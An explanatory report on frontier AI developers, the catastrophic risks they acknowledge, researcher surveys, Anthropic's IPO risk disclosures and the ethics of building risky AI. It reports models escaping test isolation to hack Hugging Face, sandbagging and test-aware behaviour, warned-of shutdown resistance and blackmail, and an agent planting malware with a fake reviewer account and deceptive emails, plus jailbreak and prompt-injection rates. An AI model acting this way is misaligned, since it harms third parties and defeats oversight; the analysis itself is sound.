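# Dangers AI developers acknowledge, the duties they accept, and the safeguards they deliver

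## AI developers, the dangers they speak of, and what counts as a safeguard

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their day. Many practitioners (the researchers, engineers and managers who build these systems or decide how to release them) say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and their companies have made commitments to prevent one. A commitment is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something specific. A safeguard is a measure in operation that lowers the chance or size of a harm. A company can make many commitments while operating few safeguards, or operate safeguards it never promised.

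### The companies

Three American companies led the field at the end of 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single index, and its November scores were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, July 2026) reported that Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also train large models. Chinese companies such as Alibaba do too.

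Few others can afford to join them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies that can pay compete hard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion while Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November. Twelve of them came out in the last six weeks, or one every three and a half days, and a company that makes a promise about its releases has to keep it for each one.

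### From training data to a product

A developer first collects and cleans a vast amount of text, images and code. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input leads to a given output. They depend heavily on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Engineers then connect the model to filters, web access and other software to make a product. The company releases it, watches how people use it and issues updates.

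Developers can add safeguards at any of these stages. They can remove documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, or look for abuse after release. They can also limit who gets access. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model both as Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. Access limits work only while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Once it publishes them for download (an "open-weight" release), it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

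OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a stage that outsiders easily overlook, when a company's staff use a model that the public does not have. ITHome's summary of the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, explains that the risk rises then because employees can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's code and internal systems.

Since every known safeguard has weaknesses, developers stack several, which they call defence in depth. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, one dangerous request in a thousand gets through, but if the same requests get past all three, one in ten does. The value of stacking therefore depends on how different the layers are, which can't be judged from their number.

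### Four groups of dangers

In a governance framework published in 2026, OpenAI listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks it assesses. Bengio and colleagues sort dangers by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society at large. For judging developers' promises, it is more useful to sort dangers into four groups, based on whom or what a safeguard would have to restrain and how far the harm has already progressed.

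Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful end, so a safeguard against it has to stop the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies acted under uncertainty, since the tests had not shown that the models would help and nobody had demonstrated such a weapon.

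In a loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them, so the safeguard has to restrain the system itself. The nearest example so far occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it. Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. California's attorney general uses the term much more broadly. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, he counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of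 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". By the stricter definition, the break-in was a precursor, but it still weakens confidence that an isolated test environment will contain the models inside it.

Concentration of power is the danger that a few companies or governments come to hold abilities that nobody else can match or check. The people who need restraining are then the system's owners. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic both have systems far more advanced than the ones they sell. The same sources said that people inside the companies were discussing whether to keep the most advanced future models for in-house use. That would reduce misuse, but it would also concentrate power by leaving the strongest systems with two firms.

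The last group is harm that AI already does to users and the public. For example, people use image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and the victim may never have used the product. Much of this is also misuse, but it deserves separate treatment because the evidence is harm that has already happened, while the case for the other groups relies more on tests and forecasts. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are.

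### From intention to safeguard

Turning a worry into a safeguard that others can rely on takes five steps. First, someone names the danger, and the company accepts a duty to prevent it. Someone then writes a rule precise enough that a violation would be clear, and staff put a measure into operation. Finally, someone outside the company gets the means to verify that the measure works. If a company promised, for example, "We will not release a model that helps make weapons," the promise could fail at any of these steps.

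In a company's safety promise, "weapons" might mean rifles, nerve agents, viruses or malicious software. Companies narrow such words through threat modelling, which means mapping who might do what harm and how. If a company pictures a novice trying to grow a pathogen, it will test how much the model helps novices. It may never test how much the model helps a trained chemist, or a novice who wants to shut down a hospital's computers. This would leave a gap in the promise even if everyone acted in good faith.

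**Accepting a duty.** A company can describe a danger at length without committing to do anything about it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for instance, calls safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) "an aspirational north star", which is openly a goal rather than a duty. A company may also make a commitment that lapses if, say, rivals do not follow. Defenders of such a condition can reply that a firm which holds back alone loses customers to a less careful one, and the dangerous model arrives anyway. The invented promise also applies only to "release", so it does not cover what the company's own staff do with the model, or what happens if someone steals it.

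**Writing the rule.** "Helps" is the hardest word in the sentence to define, because a chemistry textbook helps too. A company settles such questions in a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests its models for severe dangers and what it does when it finds them. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025. A framework usually sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Our invented company might set the threshold by experiment. It would give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and withhold the model if the first group got much further with a set of laboratory tasks.

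Some companies measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This is reasonable because withholding what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine and no AI, would avoid this problem, but it would also block some releases that add little to existing risk.

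Vague wording can undo a rule, and so can later revision. METR is an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans to update the policy among the features that companies' frameworks share, alongside conditions for halting development and schedules for testing. Updating is reasonable in a young field, but it means the rule in force when a model is released may differ from the one the public remembers.

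To put a measure into operation, a company has to run the test and build the protections, and both can fall short. A model can underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Companies therefore add red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and search for weaknesses. If a red team finds none, there may still be some, particularly if the team had little time or access.

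Researchers have got past trained refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around safeguards, attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%. A company could therefore report that its filter stops 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with ten tries would have about even odds of getting through.

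Developers also face commercial pressure at this step, because filters annoy paying customers. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous model's. Either a more accurate filter or a more permissive one would produce that drop, and telling which it was would require knowing the rate at which harmful requests get through.

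**Letting outsiders verify.** The public learns about a model mainly from its system card, the report a developer publishes on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal deployment, safeguards, and tests for set levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But the developer chooses what goes into the card. Outsiders can try to break the released product, but they cannot repeat a test that was run on a version without safeguards unless the company gives them access.

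ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, in some cases including source code and unreleased models. This access goes well beyond what a system card offers. But OpenAI chose the firms and signed the agreements with them, so their independence will depend partly on terms such as the right to publish unfavourable findings. ITPro also describes their work as centred on whether models do what their developers intend, so someone else would need to check a promise about weapons.

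### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to every promise in the chapters that follow.

1. What did the company promise?
2. What would have counted as keeping the promise?
3. What did the company do?
4. Who could check?

For the invented promise, the answer to the first question is the exact sentence, with its date and any conditions. The second calls for a test result or some other observable fact, which one should settle before looking at the company's conduct, because otherwise the outcome tends to decide the verdict. The company may only have been lucky if nobody builds a weapon, and it may have kept a weak promise even if somebody does, provided it promised a threshold and a test and carried out both faithfully. If the wording allows no answer to the second question, the finding should be that nobody could have kept or broken the promise. The fourth question separates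 a promise that a company broke from one that nobody was in a position to verify, a distinction that critics and companies both tend to blur.

### Many contributors, one system

Even when a company has plainly broken a promise, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Imagine a man makes a toxin with the help of a chatbot. A contractor had let a chemistry archive into the training data. An engineer had correctly reported that the filter stopped 93% of attacks, and a manager had judged that good enough. A second company had built the chatbot on top of the model and switched off a warning. The man is guilty, but his guilt does not determine what duties the others had. Philosophers of technology call this difficulty the problem of many hands. We ordinarily blame people who had a real choice, could foresee the result and made a difference to it, and most contributors to an AI system meet those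 conditions only partly.

One view divides responsibility among individuals according to what each did. Another assigns it to the company, which had the money, the authority and an overview that no single employee had. For broken commitments, it makes sense to start with the company, since it made the promise. But the people who made its decisions could have decided otherwise, so both views can be right. Legal responsibility is less settled. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. They also note that developers, application builders, deployers and users all contribute to the outcome.

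After something goes wrong, it is easier to assign blame if particular posts already had defined duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines some of these duties. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the group warned against a release and the leadership went ahead, an investigator with access to the records would know whose judgement to examine.

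## What people who build AI say about its dangers

Blame for a harm depends partly on whether people could foresee it, and people who build AI have talked publicly about catastrophe for years. The weight their statements deserve depends on who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain.

### Public statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", ranking the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the hundreds who signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work that underlies modern AI, also signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, chose not to, Observer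 reported. The statement included no probability, date or promise, so someone could have signed it whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two.

By 2026 several AI developers and many of their employees had become more specific about the dangers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July described by the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet, according to an Associated Press story, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic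 futures, imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as calling a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

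The best-known estimate of the risk came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) When Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Hubinger publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger said the risk from current models remained low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arising from recursive self-improvement. His estimate therefore depends on whether anyone builds such a system within the decade and how it would then behave, rather than reflecting a steady risk of about 1% a year from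 2026. The State of AI quotes him as writing that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The dates also differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies the 10% to "this decade". A reader who saw only the summary would think Hubinger's forecast was much more urgent than it was.

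Some estimates are higher. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 people and initially released 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more willing to take part, and safety team members are overrepresented.

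This makes it hard to test a claim that both Coxon and Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, have made about developers in general. Marks, speaking for himself, said that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction". "Could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. The 1,324 signatures don't settle the question either. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so most people in the industry did not sign, and those who did could want the means to slow down without expecting extinction. A better test would be an anonymous survey that asks a random sample of all staff at the frontier developers one question with a definite outcome and a date.

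### Surveys of AI researchers

The large surveys cover a different and much wider group, people who publish AI research, most of whom do not work for a frontier developer. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate survey that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024. The news site Cybernews polled a much smaller group in October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* summarises the answers.

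| Survey | Fielded | Respondents (share of those invited) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 edition | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Probability of extinction or a similar outcome from AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 edition | December 2024 | 1,580 (about 10%) | Probability of extinction or a similar outcome from AI | Median 10%, mean 18% |
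| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | Probability of a catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than 40% of respondents said at least 10% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly describes the 2024 edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The organisation's 2023 edition was larger.

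In 2023 AI Impacts asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It wrote three versions of the question, one limited to the next hundred years, and assigned them to respondents at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the others. Small changes in phrasing can therefore double the median, so the apparent rise from 5% to 10% between the survey's two editions may reflect wording as well as opinion.

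People often leave out "disempowerment" when they repeat the survey result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence with current methods, spoke of a median 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the survey question also covers a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of their affairs. And a median of 10% means that about half the respondents gave 10% or less, not that the field agrees on 10%.

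The answers also vary widely. The mean of 18% in the 2024 edition is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. For the 2023 edition, Grace and her co-authors reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The same respondents were hopeful on balance. AI Impacts asked them to divide their expectations among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. On average, they gave 52% to the two good outcomes combined and 27% to the two bad ones, including 9 points for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

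Most of the people AI Impacts wrote to never replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The organisation tried to prevent this by paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. In its most persuasive check, it looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so an excess of worried respondents is unlikely to explain the result. This does little to show that 5% is a good forecast, because these respondents had hardly considered the question.

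Other groups were under-represented, which skews the results in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and gave higher probabilities of disaster.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample and a lower response rate. They wrote to 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 entered the analysis. They give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%, in line with the 4.3% who entered the analysis. Both figures are well below the 15% that AI Impacts reached in 2023. Because 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, this survey is an even poorer guide to opinion inside the companies.

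The London finding that only 3% named existential risk and the AI Impacts result can both be true, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. People also tend to answer an open question with whatever is already on their minds, whereas a question about extinction prompts them to think about it. In the London survey, malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, which was coded separately from existential risk, so the share chiefly concerned about runaway systems is probably somewhat above 3%.

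O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, because they think it treats respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, but replies that even rough answers disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried, and that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. That seems a fair defence of asking the question, but a weak reason to use 5% or 10% in a cost-benefit calculation.

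Unlike the Cybernews poll, both large surveys predate the models of 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in. But the Cybernews poll had only 103 respondents, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. Its results still resemble the earlier ones. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 63.7% of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. When Cybernews asked for the main danger of the next ten years, however, 37.9% chose malicious use by people and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, both ahead of misaligned AI. Together, the surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the extreme danger seriously, but few consider it the main one.

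### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The public version followed in October, and 93 of its 335 pages list risk factors. In its own filing, SpaceX, a rival, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them.

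Most of the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing cover ordinary business troubles, such as losing key staff or failing to secure enough computing power. Others describe dangers that few companies have had to disclose to shareholders. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without sufficient safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warnings that models could "resist shutdown" and turn to "blackmail" to stay in operation. Anthropic also warned that models might break into other organisations' systems against the user's intention. It expects such behaviour to have more severe consequences as models gain autonomy.

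Anthropic now uses its models to help develop their successors. According to the filing, flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and models could advance faster than the company can evaluate them. Evaluation is also harder when models can tell a test from real use. Anthropic also doubted that the insurance industry as a whole could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

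These admissions reveal less than they seem to, because securities law pushes companies to disclose risks. Item 105 of the Commission's Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. If the registration statement misstates or omits a material fact, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the underwriting banks. Neither provision requires the company to estimate how likely a danger is. A company has reason to list even unlikely dangers, since omitting one that later materialises can be ruinous and including it adds only a paragraph. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

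An entry in the risk section therefore reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks the event is, but it does show that the company and its lawyers were unwilling to leave the danger out of a document they could be sued over. Before the filing, The State of AI observed that talking about existential risk had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic.

The blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, thinks it understates the danger. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as routine engineering, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If he is right, the company is asking the public to finance the development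 that its head of alignment science fears most. The filing obliges Anthropic to inform investors about that danger, but not to reduce it.

### Sincere belief, marketing or legal caution

Critics have long suspected that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. According to City AM, the British politician Darren Jones noted that some people dismiss the September warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' stock-market listings. Lawyers might also want the warnings made so that nobody can later say the company kept quiet. And the speakers might simply believe what they are saying. These explanations lead to different expectations about who gives warnings, when, and in what words.

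In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he hears the same people express fear elsewhere. This counts against the idea that the warnings are advertising, since advertising would give executives reason to sound more alarmed in public than in private. The claim rests on his word alone, though internal messages could confirm or refute it if a lawsuit made them public.

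Advertising also cannot explain the concerns of people who have nothing to sell. Hinton said in 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak about the risks. The AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about superintelligence had no product to promote either. Current employees are a harder case. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

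Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the September statements set off demands for regulation from both American parties within about a day and a half. Senator Ted Cruz, usually a strong advocate of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". The companies already feared losing control of the politics. If these warnings were meant as advertising, they failed, unless the companies hoped for rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. One could test for that by checking whether the rules a company supports would bind it more tightly than its rivals.

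The prospectus gives some support to a modified version of the marketing explanation. The Associated Press described the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as Anthropic's main selling point, and noted that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to present AI as dangerous and itself as careful, whether or not its founders believe both. But a company that used extinction to impress investors would presumably have emphasized it more than thezvi found.

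Legal caution accounts well for the prospectus's hedged wording and missing numbers, but not for the 2023 statement, which no securities rule required, or for Hubinger's estimate. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the companies' lawyers would handle such talk in their offering documents, which suggests that Hubinger had made their work harder.

Most plausibly, many individual researchers are sincere, at least one company also benefits commercially from a reputation for worrying, and lawyers shaped the filing. Developers' conduct would be better evidence than further statements. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in 2023 that dealing with AI's present effects on work, privacy and the environment costs a company money, while guarding against a machine that somehow wakes up does not. The more revenue or time developers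 give up because of the dangers they describe, the weaker his argument becomes.

### Objections to the warnings themselves

Several critics are less interested in motives than in whether the warnings are accurate or useful. Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Vice that it was misleading to put a hypothetical danger on a level with pandemics. She thought the statement drew attention away from issues such as data consent and the false information models produce. The linguist Emily Bender called the statement a "media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it was and hid the harms it was already doing, including biased decisions, surveillance and exploitative work.

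The Hugging Face break-in has weakened part of this criticism, but a break-in is very far from extinction, and the objection about priorities still applies. The London respondents also worried more about misuse and misinformation than about runaway AI. But people can attend to two dangers at once, so to show that the warnings did harm, a critic would need an example of a law, a budget or an investigation that addressed the distant danger at the expense of a present one.

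LeCun, who has since left Meta, argues that people overrate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. His worry and Scher's conflict more over remedies than over facts. Safety rules that only giant companies could afford would lead to the centralized control LeCun fears, but limiting those companies' own AI development would not necessarily do so.

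In a response to Coxon that Willison quotes, software engineer Bryan Cantrill complains that whenever someone asks how AI would kill everyone, the answer is "hand-wavy extrapolation". Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons, but he is not an expert on either. Cantrill thinks technical people abuse the public's trust when they raise an alarm they cannot substantiate, so the burden of proof is on them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the related point in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove.

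Cantrill had asked for a biologist, and the same article cites one. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains that designing a lethal virus is only the first step. The sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and a single misplaced piece ruins the result. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that a much more capable system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, the president of Scher's institute, thinks it might use an automated laboratory instead. Both replies describe something conceivable without showing that it is likely, which is Cantrill's complaint. Xing's argument is also limited, because a task too hard for today's models and most human experts might be possible for the kind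 of system Hubinger has in mind.

Researchers can't test extinction by experiment, but they can test individual steps that might lead to it, such as Larsen's assumption that an AI system would try to manipulate people into helping it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found some evidence of this by accident while testing models' hacking skills with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In the worst case, according to Willison, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for its own work, and it sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. The institute could not tell how far the model understood that these people were real. The attempt failed after another user spotted the malware and warned the others.

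## Is it right to build a technology one believes may be catastrophic?

Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the risk of extinction. In June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at frontier developers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi how such people explain themselves. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Some want to secure their own future, because they expect AI to push other people into a "permanent underclass". Others believe the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and moral defences of the work rely heavily on this belief.

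### What the profession asks of its members

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. In Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", ACM (2018) defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". The code requires professionals who cause harm unintentionally to undo or mitigate it as far as they can, and those who build harm into a system on purpose to make sure that the harm is ethically justified. ACM's example of intentional harm is a worm that a security team writes to wreck the servers of a hosting company that shelters criminals.

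An AI catastrophe would be unintended, and the duty to undo harm means little if nobody survives. Two other principles are more relevant. Principle 2.5 requires "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems. If professionals cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Principle 2.9, on security, adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that drafted the code, as saying that it answers "a thousand times" that people should not facilitate things that are bad for society.

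A frontier developer can reply that it constantly reassesses its models. The harder problem is that the prohibition in Principle 2.5 of the ACM code applies to deployment, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The code also has no principle for professionals who build a dangerous system because someone less careful would otherwise build it. It makes the public good "the paramount consideration", which both those who build and those who refuse can cite. ACM can take action against members who violate the code, but nobody needs to be a member to train an AI model.

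### Does reading the code change anything?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 34 students and 56 professionals, chosen at random, only that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that its culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most drawn from questions on a programmers' forum or an earlier study of business ethics, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

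The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In one scenario, developers could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home or stay late at the office. Among students, 27 of the 29 who had the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who didn't have it. "We were unable to find any effect", Emerson Murphy-Hill told his university's news service (NC State, 2018).

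The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In another scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50% of those without it, but even that gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The control group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, which may have influenced them in some of the same ways as the code. And the participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences for them. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect. A code might also help in ways a questionnaire can't detect, for instance by giving employees something to cite when they object.

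One of the scenarios resembled Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than principles do. But knowledge of Dieselgate was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more scrupulous anyway. Only one of the professionals mentioned the scandal. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals shown the code of ethics would have written the cheating software, as would 21 of the 56 who were not shown it.

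### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The replaceability argument is that refusing to build a dangerous technology achieves little because someone else, perhaps less careful, will build it. Its best-known philosophical example comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the colleague says, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will push the research along faster. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences alone, will conclude that George should accept. Williams objected especially that utilitarianism makes this answer look obvious, as if it hardly mattered that George himself would be doing the work.

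Jonathan Glover took up the same excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, he has robbed one person of lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, however small his effect on any one person. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't excuse herself by saying that thousands of others also worked on the model.

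But a small contribution is not the same as a replaceable one. If another bandit would replace anyone who stayed at home, staying at home would save no beans. Counting fractions of harm, as Glover does, therefore does not rebut the claim by George's colleague that the weapons will be developed anyway, and sooner if George declines.

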